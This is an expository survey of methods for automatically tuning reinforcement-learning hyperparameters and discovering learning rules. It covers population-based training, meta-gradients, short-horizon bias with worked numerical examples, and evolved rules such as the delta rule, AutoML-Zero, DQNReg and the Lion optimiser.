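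Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. In *hyperparameter collapse*, agents with low learning rates keep winning the short comparisons until no agent can explore any more. In *diversity collapse*, repeated cloning fills the population with near-copies of one agent, which may be stuck in a poor solution such as running on one leg. Selecting less often helps with both but leaves bad agents running for longer. The best interval between selections differed by task.

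Their multiple-frequency version runs four groups of eight agents, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Agents can also move between groups. If an agent from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the faster group copies the winner's weights and hyperparameters. If the faster agent wins, the slower group copies only the weights, because the faster agent may owe its lead to a learning rate that is already too low. Copying the hyperparameters in both directions gave worse results.

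In a control experiment, Doulazmi and colleagues fixed every hyperparameter at its default and let the agents copy only weights. Their method still improved scores considerably, because training outcomes vary by chance and cloning spreads the better ones. Some of the gain that people credit to tuning in population methods therefore comes from copying lucky agents. In the same experiment, ordinary PBT scored lower than independent agents on some tasks, so cloning can hurt performance even without bad hyperparameters.

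Someone still has to choose the selection interval. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) introduces a method that adjusts it automatically by restarting the process with different intervals while reusing information from the trained weights. On average across eight image-classification and reinforcement learning tasks, the method matched or beat five earlier PBT variants without a larger budget.

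*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied PBT to training language models by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The resulting models did better on reasoning and tool-use benchmarks than those from independent runs with the same total computation. This improvement could have come from better hyperparameters or from copying models that had done well by chance. The method also recovered from poor initial hyperparameters and found better ones during training, which is better evidence of tuning.

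### Meta-gradients

Population-based training (PBT) evaluates hyperparameter settings by training agents with different settings for a while and comparing their performance. A meta-gradient gives the direction in which to change a setting after a single update. To compute it, the algorithm updates the agent, measures the updated agent's performance on new experience, and differentiates that measurement with respect to the setting.

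The slot-machine player from the first section needs only one line of it. After a payout $r$, its estimate becomes $Q' = Q + \alpha(r-Q)$. On the next pull of the same machine, the payout is $r'$, and half the squared error $J' = \tfrac12(r'-Q')^2$ measures how good the new estimate was. The step size $\alpha$ affects $J'$ only through $Q'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ'}{d\alpha} = \frac{dJ'}{dQ'}\cdot\frac{dQ'}{d\alpha} = -(r'-Q')\,(r-Q).$$

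Suppose $Q = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0.1$, and the first pull pays a coin, so that $Q' = 0.64$. If the second pull pays nothing, the derivative is −(−0.64)(0.4) = 0.256, which is positive, so a larger step size would have made the error worse. With an outer step size of 0.1, the meta-gradient lowers $\alpha$ from 0.1 to about 0.074. If the second pull also pays a coin, the derivative is −0.144 and $\alpha$ rises to about 0.114. The meta-gradient raises $\alpha$ when two successive prediction errors have the same sign, because the agent is moving too slowly, and lowers it when the signs differ, because the agent is overshooting. Cumulative step-size adaptation uses the same reasoning.

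Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this down for any agent whose update is a smooth function of its settings. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\eta$ the meta-parameters, $\tau$ one batch of experience and $\tau'$ the next:

$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau,\theta,\eta), \qquad \frac{\partial J'(\tau',\theta',\eta')}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}.$$

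In the one-step case, the old weights $\theta$ are treated as constant, so $d\theta'/d\eta$ is just $\partial f/\partial\eta$, the direct effect of the setting on the latest update. The outer loop then moves $\eta$ a small step in the direction that lowers $J'$. If the setting is the learning rate of ordinary gradient descent, the meta-gradient is minus the dot product of the old and new gradients, so the learning rate rises while successive gradients point in similar directions.

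Xu and colleagues mainly tuned the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose an agent estimates the value $V(s)$ of a situation $s$ by moving it towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Increasing $\gamma$ changes the updated estimate by $\alpha V(s')$ per unit of $\gamma$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the updated estimate is too low compared with new experience and $V(s')$ is positive, the meta-gradient raises $\gamma$.

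The measurement $J'$ also needs a discount factor, which is part of $\eta'$ in the formula and stays fixed. If the search could change it, it could make the predictions look better by making them easier. With a discount of 0 and rare rewards, predicting zero would nearly always be right. Letting candidates evolve their own penalty weights carries the same danger. A person therefore still has to choose what counts as good performance, while the method tunes the settings the agent learns with.

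Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games with IMPALA, an agent that learns from many copies of itself playing in parallel. They measured the median score as a percentage of human performance, starting each game after a random number of idle moves. IMPALA scored 192% with its original discount of 0.99 and 257% when the researchers raised the discount by hand to 0.995. When meta-gradients tuned the discount $\gamma$, IMPALA scored 281% with a fixed discount of 0.99 in the meta-objective and 276% with 0.995. Tuning a second setting as well raised the best score to 288%. Raising the discount by hand therefore gained 65 percentage points, and meta-gradients gained at most 31 more. The clearest advantage of meta-gradients was that they did well with either starting discount.

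Changing $\gamma$ during training also makes the agent's existing value estimates wrong, because they were learned for the old discount. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the network the current $\gamma$ as an input. Removing that input lowered the median score on games that began from positions in human play from 268% to 183%, below the 212% of an agent without meta-gradients. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much smaller drop in its own version, from 243% to 240%, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the implementation.

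### Tuning every differentiable setting

Zahavy and colleagues extended the method to every differentiable hyperparameter in IMPALA's loss, including the discount factor, the weights on the loss terms, and a setting that controls how the agent corrects for slightly outdated experience. One version, STACX, also trains two extra policies and value estimates on the same network, each with its own self-tuned loss. The agent never uses them to choose actions and trains them only to improve the features that the main policy uses.

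STACX raised the median Atari score from 243% to 364%, and performance generally improved as the researchers let it tune more settings. On a suite of simulated control tasks, self-tuning raised the mean score from 217 to 389 out of 1,000 when the agent received measurements of the simulated body, and from 108 to 202 when it saw only images. An Atari run took 71 minutes with self-tuning and 70 without on one kind of hardware, but self-tuning made runs about 25% longer on another.

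The method still has hyperparameters, such as the settings in the outer loss and the learning rate of the outer loop. Zahavy and colleagues left most of these at published or default values. In tests on five games, STACX beat IMPALA in 72% of cases when the researchers varied the discount and in 80% when they varied one of the loss weights, but bad values hurt both agents. Settings that enter the loss through a hard cut-off caused more trouble, and the median score dropped to 301% when the meta-gradient tuned one of them.

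The settings changed irregularly during training, in ways nobody would have designed, but Zahavy and colleagues caution that this does not prove the changes were useful. Jaderberg and colleagues' test of PBT's final settings is more direct evidence that a schedule can beat a fixed value.

### Why long unrolls are difficult

These methods look only one update ahead. Looking further means *unrolling* the training, that is, treating many updates as one long calculation and differentiating through all of it. After $T$ updates,

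$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\eta} = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\left[\prod_{j=k+1}^{T}\left(I + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial\theta}\right)\right]\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \eta},$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th update, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the product runs from the latest update back to the earliest. Each term gives the direct effect of the setting on update $k$ and then follows that effect through every later update.

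The matrix $\partial f/\partial\theta$ has one row and one column per weight, so a million weights would give it a trillion entries. Programs can avoid building it by working backwards from the final result, but then they normally have to store the weights from every update. With ten million weights at four bytes each, 1,000 updates take 40 gigabytes. Working forwards avoids the storage but requires a separate calculation for each meta-parameter, which is practical for two meta-parameters but not for thousands. Xu and colleagues left the matrix out of the calculation in their Atari experiments. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), who used meta-gradients to learn DiscoRL's whole learning rule, had to recompute intermediate values and move parameters out of the accelerator's memory to make the calculation feasible.

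The long product also makes the derivative unstable. With a single weight and a loss whose curvature is $h$, each factor is $1-\alpha h$. If $\alpha h$ is 0.1, 100 factors multiply to about 0.00003, and the effect of an early update disappears. Where the loss curves downwards and $\alpha h$ is −0.1, 100 factors multiply to almost 14,000, and a small random difference early on dominates the result. A neural network's loss curves upwards in some regions and downwards in others.

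One-step meta-gradients are therefore still used. *PILOT* (2026) uses one to control an optimiser during training, explicitly to avoid differentiating through the whole run. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to tune a coefficient in an agent's loss.

*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to look further ahead without differentiating through all the updates. The method updates the agent $K$ times, then makes $L$ further updates, the last of which is an ordinary gradient step on a fixed objective. It treats the resulting agent as a target and adjusts the meta-parameters so that the first $K$ updates would have brought the agent closer to that target. Because the program differentiates only through the first $K$ updates, the target can be several updates further on with little extra computation.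 The method can measure the distance to the target by comparing the two agents' choices of action, which is often easier to work with than the difference between their weights.

Applying this method to STACX on Atari with $K=1$ raised the median score from about 350% to about 500% with a target one step away, and to about 610% with $L=4$ and a few other changes. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 30% of the improvement to looking further ahead, and the rest to the optimiser they used for the target and the way they measured distance. Their method ran about 20% slower than ordinary meta-gradients when both used a one-step lookahead, but much faster when the ordinary method had to differentiate through four updates.

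It can also tune settings outside the loss. In a small grid world where good and bad items swapped roles every 100,000 steps, it learned how often an agent should take random actions, and the agent did much better than it did with the best fixed rate. But the target needs that final step on a fixed objective. When Flennerhag and colleagues let the learned rule generate the entire target, the outer loop was training toward its own output, and learning could break down.

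### Short-horizon bias

A meta-gradient can be exactly right about the next update and still push a setting the wrong way for the whole run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this with a noisy bowl-shaped loss. Two variables are enough to show the effect:

$$L = \tfrac12\left(x^2 + 0.01\,y^2\right), \qquad x_0 = 0,\quad y_0 = 10.$$

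The bowl is steep along $x$ and very shallow along $y$. The search starts at the best value of $x$ but far from the best value of $y$, so the initial loss is 0.5, all of it from $y$. The gradient is $x$ in the first direction and $0.01y$ in the second, but each measurement of the first contains random noise $\xi$ with mean 0 and variance 1. One update with step size $\alpha$ gives

$$x_1 = -\alpha\xi, \qquad y_1 = 10\,(1-0.01\alpha),$$

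and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_1] = \tfrac12\left[\alpha^2 + (1-0.01\alpha)^2\right].$$

The first term is the error that noise adds to $x$, and the second is the error remaining in $y$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha - 0.01(1-0.01\alpha) = 0$, so the best step size for one update is 0.01/1.0001, or about 0.01. An update with this step size lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.49995.

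Now keep the step size constant for 100 updates. Each update shrinks the existing error in $x$ by a factor of $1-\alpha$ and adds fresh noise, so the variance $V$ of $x$ follows

$$V_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)^2\,V_t + \alpha^2,$$

which levels off at $V = \alpha/(2-\alpha)$. Meanwhile $y$ keeps shrinking, to $10(1-0.01\alpha)^{100}$. Once $V$ has levelled off,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{100}] \approx \tfrac12\left[\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha} + (1-0.01\alpha)^{200}\right].$$

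At $\alpha = 0.4$, this is ½(0.250 + 0.449) = 0.349. The minimum is at about 0.44, but the loss there is only 0.001 lower. At $\alpha = 0.01$, where $V$ has not quite levelled off, the loss after 100 updates is 0.492. The best step size for the whole run is about 40 times the best for a single update.

Noise in $x$ builds up over the first few updates and then stops growing, while progress in $y$ continues. A short trial therefore shows nearly all the harm of a large step size and very little of its benefit. Extending the trial to ten updates hardly helps, since the best constant step size is still only 0.012, though for fifty updates it is 0.33. Choosing the step size again before every update doesn't solve the problem either, because the best one-step choice never rises above about 0.02 in this example.

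A schedule can do much better than any constant step size. Suppose the step size is 1 for 90 updates and then falls to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to 1/11.

| Step size | Loss after 1 update | Loss after 90 | Loss after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.49995 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| 0.4 throughout | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.349 |
| 1, then 1/2 to 1/11 | 0.990 | 0.582 | 0.124 |

After 90 updates, the schedule has a higher loss than at the start. Nearly all of that loss is noise in $x$, which the last ten updates mostly average away, while the progress in $y$ remains. Any outer loop that compared these runs before the final updates would reject the best one. The same problem arises when PBT compares an agent with a high learning rate to one whose rate has already fallen.

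Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 dimensions. After 250 updates, a schedule optimised for the whole run reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for settings optimised one step at a time. They then tuned the learning-rate schedule of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 updates. After 20,000 updates, the training loss was over a thousand times higher with the schedule tuned for 100 updates than with the one tuned for 20,000, though the gap in classification errors was smaller. When they adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five updates ahead, it quickly fell to very low values, whatever its starting value.

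Wu and colleagues gave their outer loop far more computation than would be practical, to ensure it optimised its objective well. The failures therefore came from the objective. A less thorough outer loop may do better by luck, because it never reaches the bad settings that score well on its objective, but improving it would then make the trained network worse.

The bias arises only with both noise and unequal curvature. Without the noise in $x$, a single step of size 100 would solve the two-variable example. Wu and colleagues prove that, for plain gradient descent, if the bowl were equally steep and equally noisy in every direction, choosing the best step size one update at a time would also be best for the whole run. Larger batches of data reduce the noise, and optimisers that rescale the directions reduce the differences in curvature, so both should weaken the bias. Wu and colleagues also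 tried hiding the noise by using the same batch of data for all five lookahead steps, but the learning rate became so large that training was unstable.

The best horizon also changes during a run. The last ten step sizes in the example, from 1/2 to 1/11, are almost exactly what a one-step outer loop would have chosen, because little time remained for any other choice to help. *Planning to Learn* (2026) reports a similar result for a training loss that takes into account how many updates remain. On ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, fixed horizons of three updates or fewer did much worse than the ordinary loss, and those of ten or more only matched it. A horizon that shrank towards the end of training did better than both the ordinary loss and the fixed horizons.

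A short test run can also favour a learning rate that is too high for a longer run. *WSqD* (2026) tested a common schedule that holds the learning rate steady and then lowers it at the end. The best steady rate fell as training grew from 15,000 to 60,000 steps, whereas in the two-variable example longer runs favoured higher rates. The final decay probably explains the difference, since it removes much of the noise from both short and long runs. Anyone who tunes on short runs needs to know which case applies.

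### Choosing between the methods

| | What it can tune | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Any setting that can change during a run, scored by any measure | Training 20 to 40 agents or more | Frequent selection lowers learning rates too early and fills the population with copies |
| One-step meta-gradient | Many settings at once, if they affect the update smoothly | From about 1% to 25% more running time in Zahavy and colleagues' tests | Ignores everything after the next update |
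| Long unroll | The same settings, over a longer horizon | Memory for every update, or a separate calculation for each setting | The derivative can vanish or explode |
| Bootstrapped meta-gradient | The same settings and some outside the loss, such as the rate of random actions | Extra updates to make each target | Can break down if the learned rule supplies the whole target |

The choice between PBT and meta-gradients depends partly on the hyperparameter. PBT can tune whole numbers that have no useful derivative, such as how many steps of experience go into an update. But it gives each agent one score for all its hyperparameters together, so a bad value can spread along with a good one, and a few dozen agents cannot test many combinations. A meta-gradient gives a separate direction for each hyperparameter, so it can scale from tuning two numbers to tuning a whole neural network.

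When there is only enough compute to train one agent, meta-gradients are the obvious choice for tuning the discount factor and the loss weights, but they are risky for the learning rate, where short-horizon bias is strongest. PBT compares agents over a much longer horizon, typically a million steps of experience or more, but even that was too short for Doulazmi and colleagues' billion-step runs. When there is enough compute for a population, their results favour mixing short and long selection intervals, with random search on the same budget as a check. If random search does better, the outer loop is selecting too early.

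## Evolving the learning rule as a formula or program

Population-based training and meta-gradients adjust the numbers in a learning rule but leave its human-written formula unchanged. An outer loop that also changes the formula has to store it in a form where a small random edit usually gives another formula that runs. The slot-machine update $\alpha(r-Q)$ can illustrate three such forms.

- *Coefficients in a fixed formula.* A person writes a sum such as $k_1 r + k_2 Q + k_3 rQ$, and the search sets the coefficients. The values 0.1, −0.1 and 0 give the usual update with a step size of 0.1. Mutations change only the coefficients, so the search can never produce a term that the person left out, such as $r/n$.
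- *A graph of operations.* One node subtracts $Q$ from $r$, and another multiplies the result by $\alpha$. A mutation changes a node's operation or its inputs.
- *Lines of code.* The update becomes `d = r - Q`, then `d = a * d`, then `Q = Q + d`. A mutation inserts, deletes or alters a line. If the program can also store values between updates, the search can invent new kinds of memory, such as a count of pulls.

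### Ten coefficients and the delta rule

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used the first form. He evolved rules for training neural networks with a single layer of weights, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into an output between 0 and 1. After each example, the rule changed every weight $w$ using only the input $a$, the output $o$, the correct answer $t$ and the weight itself:

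$$\Delta w = k_0\,(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10}\, ot)$$

A 35-bit genome encoded the coefficients. Five bits set the overall scale $k_0$, and three bits set each other coefficient to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

The tasks were yes-or-no classifications of short patterns. To score a formula, the program trained a new network on each of 20 tasks, going through the examples ten times, and averaged how close the outputs came to the correct answers. Guessing would score 50%. A population of 40 formulas evolved for 1,000 generations, so a run tested at most 40,000 formulas. The program stopped re-measuring a formula after it had appeared 15 times, but Chalmers used no early test to reject bad formulas.

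Over ten runs, the best formulas scored between 79.2% and 98.3%. One run ended with

$$\Delta w = 4a\,(t-o),$$

which is the *delta rule*, a standard method for training such networks. It resembles the slot-machine update, with the correct answer in place of the payout, and scored 98.0%. The top formula, $8(a-0.5)(t-o)$, differs mainly in that an input of 0 also changes its weight.

Chalmers then tested the winners on ten held-out tasks. Formulas evolved on 20 tasks averaged 92.3% on those tasks and 91.9% on the new ones. Formulas evolved on a single task averaged 89.7% on that task but only 53% on new ones, barely better than guessing. Held-out scores rose with the number of evolution tasks, and with about ten they nearly matched the scores on the evolution tasks themselves. With only one task, a formula can do well by pushing the weights towards that task's solution, without learning from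 the examples.

### Starting from empty programs

The delta rule works only for a single layer. Networks with more layers usually learn by *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the error to find how much each earlier weight contributed to it. Chalmers expected that evolving backpropagation would require either a very complex encoding or a simple one designed specifically to allow it.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved learning algorithms as lines of code. Each candidate had three functions: `Setup` prepared the memory, `Predict` produced an answer, and `Learn` changed the memory after seeing the correct answer. The full list of 65 operations covered roughly high-school mathematics, such as adding, taking a sine or multiplying a vector by a matrix, and included no derivatives or machine-learning concepts. In the main experiments, all three functions started empty.

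The search repeatedly drew ten programs at random from a population, copied the best one, mutated the copy and removed the oldest program. A mutation could insert or remove an instruction, change an instruction's argument, or replace a whole function with random instructions. A program's fitness was its median score over a set of small tasks. In most tasks, the program had to distinguish two kinds of object using compressed versions of pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs.

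Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Real and colleagues measured this with random search on linear regression. They allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program length to that of a known solution, yet only about one program in ten million matched the standard method. Evolution was five times more efficient than random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

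The search therefore had to be very fast. It ran each new program on ten training and ten validation examples, and if the predictions matched those of an earlier program, it reused that program's score. This made the search four times faster, and stopping weak candidates early made it another five times faster. Each processor core could then get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that speed, 10,000 processes running for five days would cover trillions of candidates, including duplicates.

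In one experiment, randomly generated "teacher" networks supplied the correct answers. With a single teacher, evolution copied the teacher's weights into the program as constants. With 100 teachers, no fixed set of weights could work, and evolution produced a two-layer network along with the backpropagation code to train it. Chalmers had seen the same effect of task variety thirty years earlier.

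A broader search on image tasks allowed 58 operations in `Predict` and 58 in `Learn`. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. Real and colleagues then tested the best program on full-sized images, including three datasets that played no part in the search. The figures are percentages of correct answers on two-class problems:

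| Dataset | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

The evolved program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs, scaled each gradient to length one, and made its predictions with the sum of all the weights it had passed through. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques. The comparison was also easy to win, because the instruction set could not express convolution, the operation that good image networks relied on.

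Real and colleagues had to edit the evolved program by hand to move it to new tasks. A line might compute a learning rate as `v2 · v2` only because that product happened to have a good value on the small tasks, so they had to find such lines and replace them with constants they could retune.

### Evolving the loss of a value-based agent

Searching for reinforcement learning rules is harder because each score requires an agent to train in a simulated environment. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, limited the search to one part of the rule, the loss. Their agents were *value-based*: a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A standard agent of this kind, DQN, minimises

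$$L_{\text{DQN}} = \delta^2, \qquad \delta = Q(s,a) - Y, \qquad Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a').$$

The target $Y$ uses an older copy of the network to estimate the value of the best next action. Moving an estimate towards a later one in this way is called *temporal-difference learning*.

The search stored each loss as a graph of up to 20 operations. Every input and output had a type, such as "state", "action" or "number", so that the same graph could train an agent in any environment with a fixed set of actions. Fitness was the average return over all of training, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final result.

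Three checks saved computation. The search first discarded graphs that did not output a single number or did not depend on the agent's weights. It then detected duplicates by comparing each graph's outputs on ten random inputs with those of earlier graphs. By the end, about 70% of proposals were duplicates. The rest had to pass CartPole, a quick task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and about 40% of them failed. With 300 processors, a search took about three days and covered roughly 20,000 programs. Goldie and colleagues left this kind of search out of their comparison partly because programs with different operations are hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor.

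Starting from random graphs and training on CartPole and a lunar-landing task, the search rediscovered the DQN loss. With CartPole alone, it found the same loss without the discount $\gamma$. Both losses reached the maximum score on their own training tasks, so the missing discount was detectable only with the lunar-landing task.

Starting from DQN instead of random graphs raised the final training score by 40% and led to two new losses. The simpler one, DQNReg, adds a single term:

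$$L_{\text{DQNReg}} = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a).$$

The term counteracts DQN's known tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher estimate is then 1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0. DQN uses this inflated maximum in $Y$, and later updates pass the error back to earlier situations.

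Completing the square shows how the extra term changes the target:

$$\delta^2 + 0.1\,Q = \bigl(Q - (Y - 0.05)\bigr)^2 + 0.1\,Y - 0.0025.$$

$Y$ comes from the old copy of the network, so gradient descent treats it as a constant, and the last two terms have no effect on the weights. DQNReg therefore pushes each estimate towards a value 0.05 below DQN's target. The reductions build up because the next situation's estimate is also too low. With 100 steps left and $\gamma = 0.99$, they come to about 3.2. The reduction does not depend on how large the overestimate is. This fits the measurements by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which DQN's estimates were often too high, while DQNReg's were far too low and never reached the true values. The other new loss, DQNClipped, penalises high estimates mainly early in training and acts like ordinary DQN about 95% of the time.

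The same algebra shows that DQNReg is equivalent to DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. Apart from any effect on overestimation, this penalty could help by making the agent explore more, because it lowers the value of actions the agent has tried and so makes untried ones look better. This may be why DQNReg solved some held-out gridworld tasks (small mazes with keys and doors) where the other methods never earned any reward.

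DQNReg matched or beat DQN and its hand-designed successor, double DQN, on almost all the classic control tasks and gridworlds tested. It also scored higher on four Atari games, including Road Runner, where it scored 65,516 points to DQN's 39,544, although the search had never used images. The Atari result is weaker evidence because Co-Reyes and colleagues took the competing scores from earlier papers and reported the score of DQNReg's best snapshot. Later work does not settle how good the evolved losses are. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to supply the mutations, reports a median gain of 32.1% on four tasks over standard DQN, not DQNReg.

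### Lion and its larger and larger tests

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights. They started from AdamW, the usual choice for large networks. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient. It moves the weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$ and also shrinks the weight slightly (*weight decay*).

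Their search produced Lion. With $g$ for the gradient, $\theta$ for a weight, $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay, one update is

$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\bigl(\operatorname{sign}(c) + \lambda\theta\bigr), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g.$$

The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by the same amount, whether its gradient is 0.003 or 3. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. It usually needs a smaller learning rate and stronger weight decay than AdamW.

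Candidates were programs of any length built from about 45 mathematical functions. Fitness was the accuracy or text-prediction score of a very small image or language model, which took up to 20 minutes to train on one Google TPU chip. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 needed training because a quick symbolic check filtered out those that had errors or computed the same thing as an earlier program. The whole project used about 3,000 chip-days. On the small tasks, evolution clearly beat both random search and tuning AdamW's constants, even though each of these had four times as much computation. Random search also failed to match AdamW after trying over two million programs on a task that needed little computation.

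Success on the small tasks was a poor predictor of success on the large ones, some of which were over 10,000 times bigger. Chen and colleagues tracked how the best programs scored on a task about 500 times larger than the search task. At some point in a run, scores on the larger task began to fall while scores on the search task kept rising, which is called *meta-overfitting*. This began 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another. Across 50 runs, the later it began, the better the resulting programs did on the larger task.

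They therefore selected programs in stages. A program that did well in the search moved on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one 100 times larger. This saved computation, since most weak programs never reached the larger tasks. The researchers then removed lines that made little or no difference and rewrote the rest by hand.

Lion did best on images. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one vision transformer, a type of image network, from 75.48% to 77.44%. When training an image generator, it matched AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On ResNet-50, an older design, the gain was only 0.11 percentage points. For language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, Chen and colleagues found no difference in how well the models predicted text, though those trained with Lion did slightly better on question-answering and similar tests.

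Two later comparisons found that Lion has no general advantage on language models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimisers separately. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. The separate tuning mattered because changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser could easily look good against the untuned version. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that Lion beat AdamW on a model with 124 million weights when batches were large and the learning rate rose slowly at the start. On a model with 720 million weights, Lion did poorly even with large batches. Neither paper tested image models, so they don't contradict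 Lion's best results, which were on those models. Lion also still saves memory, since the saving follows from its formula.

### How much the designers had already supplied

Chalmers acknowledged that his formula could express the delta rule. About one in 1.5 million genomes encodes some version of it, so 40,000 random formulas would include one about 3% of the time. Evolution found it in roughly 20% of runs, so the search helped, but Chalmers had already made sure that the search space contained the rule.

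The rediscovery of backpropagation depended even more on the experiment's designers. In the teacher experiment, Real and colleagues allowed only operations that appear in two-layer networks and fixed the length of each function to that of a known solution. This is close to the rigged encoding that Chalmers predicted. Their broader image search is better evidence of discovery, and so is an experiment that started from the working network and changed only the training conditions. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, which helps prevent overfitting, but none did with 800 examples. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could be ten times longer. The starting program contained neither technique, and each appeared mainly where it was useful.

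For the DQN loss, the designers supplied networks that output a value for every action, an operation that takes the maximum of a list, and the discount factor as an input. Seven operations are enough to combine these into temporal-difference learning. DQNReg adds one term to the human-written DQN loss, and even that term's coefficient came from the designers, whose list of operations included multiplication by one tenth.

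Lion is also close to its starting point. AdamW divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$, while the evolved program divided $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$, which gives the sign of $m$. Researchers had already designed optimisers by hand that used the sign of the gradient. The new part was using one average to choose the direction and a longer one for memory. This helped on a small vision transformer, where Lion reached 79.46% accuracy, compared with about 78.2% for versions of Lion with a single average and 78.89% for AdamW. People also shaped the final formula. The constants in the raw program combine to a memory factor of about 0.998, but rounding them before combining them gives Lion's 0.99.

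The choice of functions also limited what the search could find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not express advanced second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss. Their list also had no matrix multiplication, so Lion's search could not have found the hand-designed optimisers Muon and SOAP, which rely on it, even with more computation. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the fastest optimisers were all matrix-based, although their speed advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion weights. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that Muon and SOAP still beat AdamW on models with several billion weights.

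## Learning rules represented by neural networks

The search that produced Lion could use only the functions on its designers' list, whereas a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function of its inputs. The outer loop then only has to set the network's weights. Because a small change in the weights makes a small change in the agent's updates, the outer loop can follow a gradient instead of testing one edit at a time. But nobody can read thousands of weights the way they can read a formula like $\delta^2 + 0.1\,Q$.

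### One network that trains another

An *agent network* maps situations to actions and starts from random weights on each task. A *rule network* takes in what the agent did and received, and outputs the information the agent needs to update its weights. The outer loop adjusts the rule network over many tasks. People then freeze the rule network and use it to train new agents, just as they would use DQN.

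A rule network can output either a loss, which the agent reduces by gradient descent, or a *target*, a value that one of the agent's outputs should move towards. In the slot-machine update, the loss is $\tfrac12(r-Q)^2$ and the target is the payout $r$.

Suppose an agent picks machine A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. It pulls A and wins a coin, and the rule network outputs the target probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The usual measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

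$$D = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.092.$$

One gradient step of size 1 on the scores behind the probabilities raises the chance of picking A from 0.6 to about 0.69. The design does not itself make a win raise the probability of the winning action. An untrained rule network outputs arbitrary targets, and the outer loop has to train it to favour winning actions, using the fact that such targets produce agents that earn more.

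### From simulated robots to Atari

Early rule networks replaced only part of the learning rule. Evolved Policy Gradients (2018) used a network to compute the policy's loss, and trained that network with a modern form of evolution strategies, which estimates a slope from random changes. If a meta-parameter is 0.5, the outer loop might train one agent with 0.54 and another with 0.46. If they score 120 and 100, the estimated slope is 20/0.08 = 250, so the outer loop raises the parameter. Each estimate requires complete training runs, but the computer doesn't have to store the updates or differentiate through them.

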